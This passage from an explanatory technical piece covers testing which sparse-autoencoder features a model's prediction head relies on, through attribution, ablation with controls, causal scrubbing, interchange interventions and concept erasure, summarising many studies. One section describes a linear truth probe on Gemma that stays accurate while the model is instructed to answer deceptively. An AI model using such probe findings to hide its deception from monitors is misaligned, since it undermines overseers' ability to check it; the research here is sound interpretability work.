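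Researchers can partly check an estimate without running the exact test. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first and treat a high ratio as a sign that the estimate is unreliable. In one model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

Their correction can make the estimate worse when the edit is large. On the names task in the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, adding the second term increased the error for the most important attention heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. The levelled-off head above shows why steps help. At f = 2, both the slope and its rate of change are 0, so the second term adds nothing. Five steps from 2 down to 0 recover 0.8 of the true change of 1.

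### Weights and gradients in a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues test rankings by weight and by gradient against ablation in Gemma. Their linear probe on the model's layer 20 representation separates true from false statements almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), even though the model is told to answer deceptively. They used an SAE with 16,384 features to examine which features the probe reads and which affect the model's own choice between "True" and "False".

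They ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking uses the absolute value of w·dᵢ, where w is the probe's direction. The model ranking uses the average absolute gradient of the model's margin between "True" and "False". Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is. The two top-16 lists shared only 2 features, and the top-200 lists shared 22. The overlap was 11–14% at each size they report, which is far more than chance, but the lists were mostly different. The rank correlation over all features was only 0.10.

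The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed. They also measured how much the probe's reading changed relative to its original value.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by weight and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
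| Top of the model ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The 16 features in the first set were selected by training so that their combined contributions, fᵢ(w·dᵢ), reproduce the probe's output. Only 3 of them were also among the 16 features with the largest w·dᵢ. Removing the first set changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction from the representation, which changed 18.1% of answers.

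The probe is itself a linear head, and its results fit the formula. The features chosen by weight and activation changed its output more than twice as much as those chosen by weight alone. Even in a linear head, a large weight on a feature that rarely fires has little effect.

The calculation isn't exact for the model's answer, because many non-linear layers follow layer 20. Removing the features at the top of the probe ranking took away 13.9% of the representation's length. Removing the features high in both rankings took away only 5.7% but changed twice as many answers, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference in answers changed.

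The low figure for the top of the model ranking is weaker evidence against gradients than it may appear. The ranking was nearly unrelated to how active the features were (a correlation of 0.07), so the top features could have been ones that rarely fire. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test a set chosen by gradient times activation, which the linear formula would suggest and attribution methods normally use. Their experiment shows that gradients alone are a poor way to choose features, but not how well gradient times activation would have done.

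Ranking by absolute value also hides the direction of each effect. When the researchers removed more of the features that ranked highly in both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The last features removed pushed the margin the other way and undid much of the earlier change. With signed estimates, the researchers could have partly anticipated this, because positive and negative contributions would partly cancel when added.

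The order of the sets was stable across five random samples of the data. The gap narrowed when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features that ranked highly in both lists changed 12.2% of answers, while the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%. The effect varied by topic, from 24% of statements about Spanish–English translation to none in two of the twelve categories.

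All of these results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task with a deceptive instruction. The SAE's reconstruction also left out a fair amount of the representation (normalised error of 0.21). Another dictionary might divide the probe's direction differently and produce a different overlap, so the 12% may not be typical of probes in general.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to estimate every component's effect, then testing the highest-ranked components exactly. The exact tests rule out components whose effects were overestimated, but don't find those whose effects were underestimated. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the effects they may have missed.

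A filter saves less work when the prediction head is small. PolarBERT's SAE has 1,024 features, and testing each one on an event requires rerunning only the final stage, since the earlier stages and the representation stay the same. In such a model, researchers can usually ablate every feature and have little reason to rely on an estimate.

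## How is a per-feature ablation test run, and what have such tests found?

An ablation test replaces a feature's activation with an uninformative value, reruns the head and measures how much the output changes. Most of the work goes into ruling out other reasons the output might change or stay the same.

### Setting up the test

The researcher first writes down a claim that could turn out to be false, specifying the inputs and the output measure. For example, "On messages that mention a weapon, removing the weapon feature lowers the score by at least 0.5 on average" is specific enough to test, whereas "The detector uses the weapon feature" is too vague. Setting the minimum effect in advance, as PolarBERT did, makes it harder to treat a tiny effect as important.

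Averaging a feature's effect across inputs can hide effects that differ between them. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features from a language model in many contexts and recorded the change in every token's logit. For most features, the changes had no consistent direction. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt should raise a different token's logit each time, so its average effect on any particular token could be close to zero. Measuring the size of the change on each input before averaging is therefore safer.

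The researcher then chooses features on one set of inputs and tests them on another. Suppose 1,000 features have no effect, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.32, but on new inputs that feature's measured effect would average zero.

Before removing any features, the researcher checks that the head gives nearly the same output for the SAE's reconstruction, b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, as for h. If it doesn't, ablating features one by one can't fully show what the head uses.

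There are two sound ways to remove the feature. One keeps the reconstruction error e in place, so that only the chosen feature changes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does this by zeroing features in the reconstruction and adding the original error back. The other compares the reconstructions with and without the feature, leaving e out of both. For a linear head, the two methods give the same result.

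A common mistake is to compare the original output with the output from an edited reconstruction. For a linear head, the difference is then

w·e + fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

which includes the effect of losing the reconstruction error. If w·e is 2, a feature that the head completely ignores will appear to have an effect of 2, and so will every other feature that the head ignores.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

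The edited representation is h′ = h + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ, as before. The three usual replacement values are:

- Zero ablation: f′ᵢ = 0
- Mean ablation: f′ᵢ = (1/n) Σₓ fᵢ(x), the feature's average over n reference inputs
- Resample ablation: f′ᵢ = fᵢ(x′), the feature's activation on another input x′, chosen at random

The choice of replacement value makes little difference for a rarely active feature. If the weapon feature fires on 1% of messages with an activation of 3, its mean is 0.03, and a random replacement is zero 99% of the time. For features that are often active, the methods can give considerably different results.

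In the invented threat detector, whose head ignores the weapon feature c and computes 4s − 2 from the capitals feature s, the three methods give these results:

| Edit | Average size of the change in score | Decisions changed | Messages flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ablation of c | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| s set to zero | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| s set to its mean, 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| s resampled | 2 | 50% | 50% |

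Setting s to zero turns every flag off. Resampling s changes its value in half of the messages, which turns off half of the flags and adds the same number of new ones. The share of flagged messages stays the same, so measuring only that share would miss the effect of resampling.

Mean ablation raises the score of some messages by 2 and lowers the score of others by 2, leaving every message with a score of exactly 0. No message is flagged, but a slightly lower threshold would flag them all. For any linear head, the signed changes in score from mean ablation sum to zero over the inputs used to calculate the mean.

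All three methods correctly show that the head ignores c, although c matches the detector's decision in 90% of messages. They would work even if c and s had the same value in every message, because the edit creates the combinations missing from the data. (Whether the head's response to such artificial combinations is meaningful is a separate problem.)

### Controls and further checks

Removing almost anything from a representation may do some harm, so the researcher repeats the test on control features that fire about as often and as strongly. The controls must be active on the same inputs, because zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing and would make any real effect look large by comparison.

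The researcher also checks that the output is still well formed, because a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model has lost one piece of information or no longer gives sensible answers. A language model should still produce grammatical text, and a classifier should still perform normally on inputs where the feature is irrelevant.

Testing many features produces false positives. At a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 irrelevant features would pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k results.

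The number of controls can limit how small a p-value gets. If ablating a feature does more harm than ablating any of 20 controls, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If only one of 1,000 features has a real effect, the procedure accepts it only if its p-value is at most 0.00005, which would take about 20,000 controls. Researchers can use fewer if they assume that the controls' effects follow a known distribution, but the result then depends on that assumption.

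To help show how the head uses a feature, a researcher can multiply the feature's activation by several values, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and plot the output. A linear head gives a straight line, whereas PolarBERT's direction head made larger errors when researchers either increased or decreased its brightness-support feature.

Finally, the researcher adds the feature to inputs where it was absent, preferably at a strength it normally reaches. This tests whether adding the feature is enough to change the output, whereas removal tests whether the output needs the feature on inputs that have it. In the invented detector, switching s on in lower-case messages flags them all, and switching c on in messages without weapons changes nothing.

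### Four recent ablation studies

Four studies from 2026 reached very different results, partly because their designs differ. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed features for people's names from the language model GPT-2 small. Hoang and colleagues removed features that fire when Gemma-2-2B follows rules given in its prompt. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a classifier of aircraft photographs. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, studied a model that forecasts time series.

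| Study | Features removed | Result | Control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munigety | One name feature at a time | Margin for the correct name falls by 0.67 | None reported |
| Hoang and colleagues | Nine features together | Accuracy falls from 100% to 18.4% | 20 matched sets, average accuracy 93.6% |
| Sharma | One visual feature at a time | No classification changes | Random features |
| Mishra | One feature at a time | Forecasts get worse in all 392 tests | None reported |

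Munigety used the same sentence-completion task as Makelov and colleagues, in which GPT-2 chooses between two names, and trained an SAE with 1,024 features. For each of 16 names, at least one feature fires strongly when that name is the correct answer. The test measured the model's margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Removing a feature lowered this margin from about 3.8 to 3.1 on prompts where its name was correct, so the model still strongly preferred the right answer.

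Removing fifteen of these features together left 98.4% of prompts correct, and Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways to find the name. But each prompt has only one correct name, so removing the features for other names should hardly matter. The ten most selective features cover ten different names. If each prompt lost only the feature for its own name, and the names were equally common, the average margin would fall by 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42, which is close to the actual fall of 0.39. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about redundancy. Removing several features that respond to the same name would be a better test.

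Zeroing the features had almost no effect on prompts where another name was correct. This doesn't rule out general damage, because the features are barely active on those prompts and zeroing them could change very little. Munigety also found a correlation of −0.56 between how selective a feature is and how much its removal matters, but with only ten features, this could easily be due to chance.

The effect of removing a feature also depended on the wording of the prompts. When Munigety replaced wording such as "John gave" with "it was John who handed", the features still fired nearly as strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A test on the original wording would have overestimated how much the model relies on these features for the new wording.

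Hoang and colleagues have much better evidence against general damage. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to find the relevant words in a new list and give the right label. The researchers removed nine features that were active on at least 90% of examples, at the last position in the prompt, and restored the reconstruction error. For comparison, they removed 20 control sets, each made up of nine other features with similar firing rates and strengths. Removing the original nine features left accuracy at 18.4%, almost 19 standard deviations below the controls' average.

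The large effect doesn't contradict the small one in GPT-2. All nine features are active on nearly every prompt, so the ablation removes most or all of them at once on each prompt. The model clearly relies on the set of features, but the experiment doesn't show whether it relies on each one individually or what they represent. They may not be contentful, since a feature that marks the end of a prompt or the format of a list could also pass the selection rule.

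The result also depends heavily on the SAE. For the same model and task, Hoang and colleagues used the same rule to select 25 features from another type of SAE. Removing them left accuracy at 76.5%, compared with 93.4% for controls. In a simple copying task, removing five features from that SAE left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for controls. This last difference is highly statistically significant, but few people would regard 2.6 percentage points as evidence that the model depends strongly on the features.

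### When every ablation does harm, or none does

Sharma picked eight features by hand, including ones for landing gear and passenger windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. The classifier divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid, represents each position separately and averages the representations. Zeroing a feature at its most active position lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 when the feature was zeroed at all 49 positions. Neither edit changed any classification.

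Blurring the same part of the photograph had a much larger effect. When Sharma blurred the 3 by 3 block of positions around the most active one, the logit fell by 4.5 and 22% of classifications changed. Blurring a block elsewhere in the image changed only 4.5% of classifications. The classifier evidently uses something in that region, but the selected feature contributes little by itself. Blurring removes everything in the region, including details that activate other features.

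Measuring these results relative to the SAE's reconstruction is sound, but the control features are less informative. Sharma chose them at random, and a random feature is probably inactive on most images, where zeroing it does nothing. The controls' near-zero effects therefore don't show how much damage removing a feature as active as the labelled one would do, so they are weak evidence that even the small effect of 0.098 is specific to the labelled feature.

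Mishra found the opposite. All 392 ablations increased the forecasting model's error, and the paper concludes that each tested feature carries information that the model uses and can't recover from other features. But because every feature passed, the test can't distinguish important features from unimportant ones, and the paper had no matched controls to show how much any removal would increase the error.

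The figures for the final layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the past values, suggest a simpler explanation. Mishra removed 200 features one at a time, and each removal increased the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. The model is unlikely to rely equally on 200 different features. When Mishra removed them cumulatively, the error barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58.

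Both results would follow if replacing the representation with the SAE's reconstruction alone raises the error by about 2.37. Mishra inserts the edited reconstruction into the model and compares the resulting error with the original model's, without describing any correction for what the reconstruction leaves out. Each single ablation would then include the same fixed increase, and removing more features would not add to it. Running the model with the reconstruction and no ablation would show whether this explanation is correct.

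A fixed increase in error from any ablation can't fully explain the results in the middle encoder layer, where the median increase was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61. These features seem to differ in importance. However, removing 64 features together brought the total error to only 25.32, well below the 38.61 increase from removing one feature alone. If that feature was among the 64, as the selection rule suggests, its removal may have caused general damage that the other removals partly offset.

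### Single-token features and the choice of SAE

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used controls and corrected for multiple tests in a larger study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They looked for features that respond to one token and its variants, such as different forms of the same word. Removing a feature for a token should lower that token's logit, so the expected effect is unusually clear.

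They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit. As controls, they removed other features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. They repeated this for every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in total. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 layers. Given the correction, no more than about nine of these results should be false positives.

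Cho and colleagues had chosen the features because their directions resemble a token's embedding, the vector the model first uses to represent that token. Some language models use the same vectors in the prediction head, so this choice could have produced part of the result. The researchers therefore also compared the features with others that match embeddings about as closely. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

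Many of the effects are small. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered its token's logit by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of such removals changed the logit by more than 0.1. The average for number features was larger, at 0.522. Effects also tended to be larger in late layers, where there is less processing between the feature and the head.

The choice of SAE affected the results even within the same language model. In Gemma-3-1B, single-token features from one family of SAEs had significant effects in 9 of 26 layers, while features from another had them in 18 of 25. Cho and colleagues report that features from a third family, LlamaScope, are easier for the model to replace. But they tested LlamaScope on Llama-based models and the other SAEs mostly on Gemma, so the models may account for part of that difference. Either way, a developer who switches SAEs should repeat the ablations.

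### Using ablation to change a classifier

Marks and colleagues used ablation to correct a classifier as well as to study it. They applied their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), to the profession classifier trained on male professors and female nurses, which had learnt to rely heavily on gender.

The researchers used attribution to find 67 features that affected the classifier's accuracy on its training data. A person inspected each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women. The researchers set those 55 to zero. In another version, they also retrained the classifier on the original biased data with the features still removed. They tested all versions on data in which gender didn't predict profession.

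| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

When the 55 features were removed, the classifier's answers moved in the direction expected from the features' labels, and its accuracy on profession improved. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would normally make the classifier less accurate. The classifier must have relied on at least some of the features, but removing them together doesn't show that it relied on each one.

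The content labels were also useful. Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, which a developer would not normally have. This also gave an accuracy of 88.5%, so choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with the balanced data. But the people judged only features that attribution had already linked to the classifier's output, so the experiment doesn't suggest that anyone could have found the important features from their content labels alone.

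Critics object that the task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Pronouns and titles reveal gender in most of these biographies, so features tied to single tokens are enough for the task. Removing only ten features just after the embedding layer, before the model combines information from different words, produces most of the improvement. Training a new classifier on text with pronouns and gendered titles deleted works about as well as SHIFT with retraining, and requires no SAE.

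The objection doesn't cast doubt on the classifier's reliance on gender, but it limits what SHIFT's success implies for harder cases. For example, a threat detector might need to distinguish a real threat from a joke about one, and there may be no list of words, or of features tied to single words, that separates them.

Later work turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. The version in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests, selects features by their attribution to a probe for the unwanted property and removes them from a biased classifier. It then measures how much the classifier's accuracy on the intended task improves. A related test removes the features most important to one class's probe and checks whether the probes for other classes still work.

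*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious problems with both tests. In one, when 500 features were removed, scores fell as SAEs received more training, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. The related test was very noisy. Five runs on the same SAE, with 50 features removed, gave an average score of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. These scores are meant to rank SAEs, so the problems don't invalidate a controlled ablation on a particular head, but they are a good reason to check whether its result holds with a new random seed and a different number of removed features.

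### The cost of testing every feature

Testing each of 65,536 features on 1,000 inputs would take about 65 million edited runs. Zero ablation needs far fewer, because it has no effect on inactive features. If 80 features are active on a typical input, 80,000 runs are enough. Mean and resample ablation can switch on a feature that was off, so inactive features must be tested too.

Screening by attribution further reduces the number of edited runs. If the researcher runs the exact test on only the 100 features with the largest estimated effects, and each is active on 5% of the 1,000 inputs, the test needs 5,000 edited runs. The reduction is greater when the search covers many layers. Marks and colleagues had SAEs for several components in every layer of their model, with more than half a million features in total, and screening left 67 for a person to inspect.

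Researchers who ablate only a shortlist of features still have to run matched controls, which should include features left off the shortlist. If they ablate every feature, they already have the results for any control.

A head may rely on a particular feature even if the estimate for it is low, but testing one named feature exactly takes little compute. If the weapon feature is active on 50 of the 1,000 messages, zeroing it takes 50 extra runs, and zeroing 20 control features with the same firing rate takes 1,000 more.

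## What do scrubbing and concept erasure add to single-feature ablation?

Ablating the weapon feature shows whether a threat detector relies on that one feature. A developer defending the detector usually needs a broader claim, such as that it flags messages for what they threaten and not for how they are written. That claim concerns a set of features and can be true even if removing any one of them changes little. To test it, a researcher removes the whole set to see whether the predictions fail, and separately keeps only the set to see whether they persist.

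### Removing the set and keeping only the set

A set of features is necessary for a head's predictions if the predictions fail without it. It is sufficient if the predictions still succeed when the researcher replaces everything else in the representation, including the reconstruction error. If the error stays in place, the head may get information from it that the set doesn't supply.

To put both results on one scale, let P₁ be the head's normal performance, P₀ its performance when the whole representation comes from an unrelated input, and P its performance after the edit. The recovered-performance score is

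R = (P − P₀) / (P₁ − P₀)

Suppose a detector classifies 95% of test messages correctly with its normal representation (P₁) and 50% with an unrelated one (P₀). If it classifies 86% correctly with only the contentful features, the score is (86 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 0.8. If it classifies 59% correctly without them, the score is (59 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 0.2. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the plain ratio P/P₁, which would give a set with no useful information a score of 50/95, or 0.53. Subtracting P₀ gives such a set a score of 0, which makes accuracy figures easier to interpret.

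The two experiments can give different results. If a head flags a message when either of two weapon features is active, and the two are always active together, each feature is sufficient but neither is necessary. PolarBERT's brightness-support feature is probably the opposite, since the direction head depends on it but could hardly predict a neutrino's direction from it alone.

The complete representation is always necessary and sufficient, so a large set can pass both tests and still be weak evidence. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the set with random sets of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) also tests whether a circuit, a set of components thought to produce a behaviour, is minimal. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.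 The components left out may handle unusual cases, which could matter most for safety.

### Causal scrubbing

Keeping only the contentful features can show that they carry enough information for the task, but not that their labels describe this information. Causal scrubbing tests the labels as well. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from a group that works on AI safety, describes a procedure with these steps:

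1. Draw the network as a graph of computations that lead from the input to the output. The researcher may redraw the graph, for example by splitting the representation into two parts, if the output stays the same on every input in the dataset.
2. Draw the hypothesis as a smaller graph whose nodes are properties of the input, such as "mentions a weapon", and match each node to the part of the network that supposedly represents it.
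3. Choose a reference input at random and work backwards from the output.
4. Where a part of the network matches a property, choose another input with the same value of that property and use its activity instead. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into that part.
5. Where a part matches nothing in the hypothesis, use its activity on a completely random input.
6. Compute the output with all the replacements in place, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with the original.

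Scrubbing can be a short procedure for a prediction head. It replaces the activations of the contentful features with those from another message that has the same labelled content, and takes the rest of the representation from an unrelated message. Suppose the weapon feature fires more strongly on messages that also contain insults, and the head uses this. Keeping the feature's original activation would preserve the information about insults. Scrubbing removes it, because the replacement message mentions a weapon but may contain no insult, and the resulting fall in performance shows that the label is incomplete.

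Redwood Research prefers to replace a feature's activations with those from random real inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because researchers usually want to test whether a head uses the information the feature carries about the current input. A head may depend on the activations staying within their usual range even if it gains no relevant information from them. Activations from random inputs stay within that range but are unconnected to the current input.

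### A false hypothesis with a good score

In the invented threat detector, whose head computes 4s − 2, the weapon feature c equals the capitals feature s in 90% of messages. Suppose a researcher believes that only c matters, treats the representation as a single node, and matches this node to c. Scrubbing then replaces each message's representation with that of another message that has the same c.

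A message that mentions a weapon is in capitals with probability 0.9, and so is its replacement. The detector flags both with probability 0.81 and neither with probability 0.01. For messages that don't mention a weapon, these two probabilities are swapped. The replacement therefore preserves 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of decisions. Two unrelated messages get the same decision half the time, so a hypothesis that names the wrong feature gets a recovered score of (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.64.

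| What the edited representation contains | Decisions preserved | Recovered score |
|---|---|---|
| Another message with the same c | 82% | 0.64 |
| The original c, with s from an unrelated message | 50% | 0 |
| Another message with the same s | 100% | 1 |
| The original s, with c from an unrelated message | 100% | 1 |

The second row shows the mistake. If the researcher draws c and s as separate nodes, the hypothesis that only c matters implies that s can come from any message, and the score falls to zero. The first test didn't break the association between c and s, because messages with the same c usually had the same s too.

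In this example, the misleading score is the square of the correlation between the features, 0.8² = 0.64. If the features agreed in 99% of messages, the score would be 0.96. Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing can't distinguish features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset, and may not expose a hypothesis that confuses two highly correlated ones. It suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way lowers its score the most. Splitting the representation into c and s is one such change.

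A hypothesis can also score high while including an unnecessary feature. The hypothesis that both c and s matter would score 1, because every replacement message would then have the same s as the original. To show that c belongs in the hypothesis, the researcher has to drop it and check whether the score falls, and here it doesn't.

Exact matching is also awkward for continuous properties. Two neutrino events will almost never have exactly the same total light, so a researcher scrubbing PolarBERT would have to group events into brightness ranges and accept some variation within each. Scrubbing also can't test a claim about a combination of properties that occurs in only one input.

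### What did scrubbing find in small models?

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They hypothesized that three of its attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains as many opening as closing ones, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The researchers also made claims about where these heads get their information. The score is 100% for the original model's loss and 0% for the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. The hypothesis scored 88% with the further claim about the first two heads, 84% with the one about the third, and 72% with both.

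A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, here up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so it has more chances to fail. Scores are therefore hard to compare between hypotheses that differ in detail, and the fall to 72% doesn't mean the most detailed hypothesis is the worst.

The second application was to a two-layer language model that completes repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text, the model tends to predict B after the next A. A simple account of how its attention heads do this recovered only 35% of performance. Allowing information to flow through additional paths, including comparisons of three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

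It is unclear how high a score an explanation should get. A few months after publication, one author commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and wasn't sure whether the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. Buck Shlegeris, whom another comment identifies as an author, later described the results as negative and said they helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Others were more positive, and one commenter reported that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

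These doubts apply most strongly to explanations of a whole network. A hypothesis about which features a small head uses involves far fewer steps, and the researcher can at least compare its score with those of rival hypotheses and random feature sets.

### Interchange interventions

Scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when the hypothesis implies that it should, while an interchange intervention checks that it changes as predicted. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the activity that supposedly represents a variable from the source run into the base run. The researcher then makes the same change in the hypothesised algorithm and checks whether its output matches the network's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simpler algorithm faithfully describes a network in this sense.

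Suppose the hypothesis is that the threat detector flags a message exactly when c is on. The researcher copies c from a random source message into a random base message and leaves s unchanged. In half of the pairs, c has the same value in both messages, so the copy changes nothing. The hypothesis's prediction is right in 90% of those pairs because c usually matches the detector's decision. In the other half, the copy changes c and therefore the predicted decision, but the head still follows s, so the prediction is right only 10% of the time.

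Agreement over all pairs is 50%, which could look like partial success, so researchers should report results separately for the pairs in which the variable changes. They also need to copy only the feature in question. Copying the entire representation would copy s along with c, and the false hypothesis would then be right in 90% of cases.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces such tests back to 2020, when researchers used an early version to study how transformers handle negation and relations between word meanings. It also notes that researchers have to choose which parts of the network to test, and may miss a real causal structure if they choose the wrong ones. More recently, researchers have used the technique to compare interpretability methods. Barez and colleagues describe RAVEL (2024), a benchmark that uses interchange interventions to check whether a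 method has found the features for a given concept, and MIB (2025), which has standard tasks for testing circuits and causal variables. A good result on such a benchmark supports the method, but a developer still has to run the test on the head that an assurance argument is about.

### Erasing a concept from the whole representation

Both scrubbing and feature ablation require the researcher to specify where the concept is represented. If a sparse autoencoder splits a concept into many features or leaves part of it in the reconstruction error, removing the labelled features won't remove the concept. Concept erasure instead uses examples labelled with the concept to remove whatever a linear probe can use to predict it.

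Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this by repeatedly training probes. The researcher trains a linear probe with weight vector w to predict a two-valued concept, then removes the probe's direction from every representation:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The edited representation has no component along w, so that probe no longer works. The researcher trains a new probe on the edited representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer. If the concept has many possible values, each round can remove many directions.

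Because of its stopping rule, INLP can also remove concepts that are correlated with the target. In the threat detector, the first probe for weapons finds the direction of c, and INLP removes it. A second probe can still predict weapons from capitals with 90% accuracy, so INLP removes the direction of s as well. The head then gives every message the same score. A researcher might easily conclude that the head relied on mentions of weapons, although it never used c.

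Any method that makes weapons linearly unpredictable has to alter s, because s predicts weapons. A later method, LEACE, makes a smaller change, which it calculates directly from the covariances between the representation and the concept. In this example, it would move every score by 1.6 but leave every decision the same. If the researcher fitted either method on messages in which c and s were independent, it would remove only c, and the head's output wouldn't change.

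A drop in performance after erasure is therefore ambiguous, because the head may have used the concept or something that usually accompanies it. If performance doesn't change after a thorough erasure, the evidence is stronger, and it suggests that the head used neither the concept nor anything else the erasure removed.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what BERT needs to predict words. They erased one grammatical property at a time from the final representation, passed the result to the layer that predicts the word, and measured the change in accuracy.

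Amnesic Probing used two controls for its erasure method, INLP. The first removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second supplied the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the final layer. If this restores accuracy, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, INLP must also have removed something else that the model needed.

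Without any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property erased | Accuracy of a probe (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
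| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but erasing the boundary information did not hurt the model's predictions. Broad part of speech was only slightly easier to decode, yet erasing it lowered prediction accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation across the six properties between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

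The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. INLP removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much harm. Supplying the correct relation and retraining restored accuracy to only 73.8%, compared with at least 92.7% for the other properties. Elazar and colleagues still conclude that grammatical relations matter for predicting words, but acknowledge that the edit must also have removed unrelated content.

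Initial accuracy was high in these tests because BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as it usually is in training, initial accuracy was about 57%. Erasing information about where phrases start and end then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter a little when the word is hidden, so a finding that the head ignores them would apply only when the word is visible.

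The averages also hide large differences between kinds of words. When the words were hidden from BERT, erasing the broad part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. There are few determiners and thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech narrows the options much more for a determiner. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

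INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased the broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered much of it. If no linear probe can recover a property from the edited representation, a linear head that reads that representation directly can't either, because a threshold on the head's output is itself a linear probe. A non-linear head might still recover the property. For example, suppose a message mentions a weapon exactly when two binary features have different values. If all four combinations were equally common, no linear probe could detect the mention, but a non-linear head could.

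### Is the erasure complete and selective?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such edits work. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" and checked whether it preferred "locks" to "lock". The verb must agree in number with the subject, "boy", not the nearer noun, "keys". They edited BERT's representation of the subject's number and used separately trained probes to check the number encoded for each noun.

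An edit is complete if it fully removes or changes the intended property, and selective if it leaves the other one alone. For the removal of a two-valued property, completeness is

1 − 2|p − ½|

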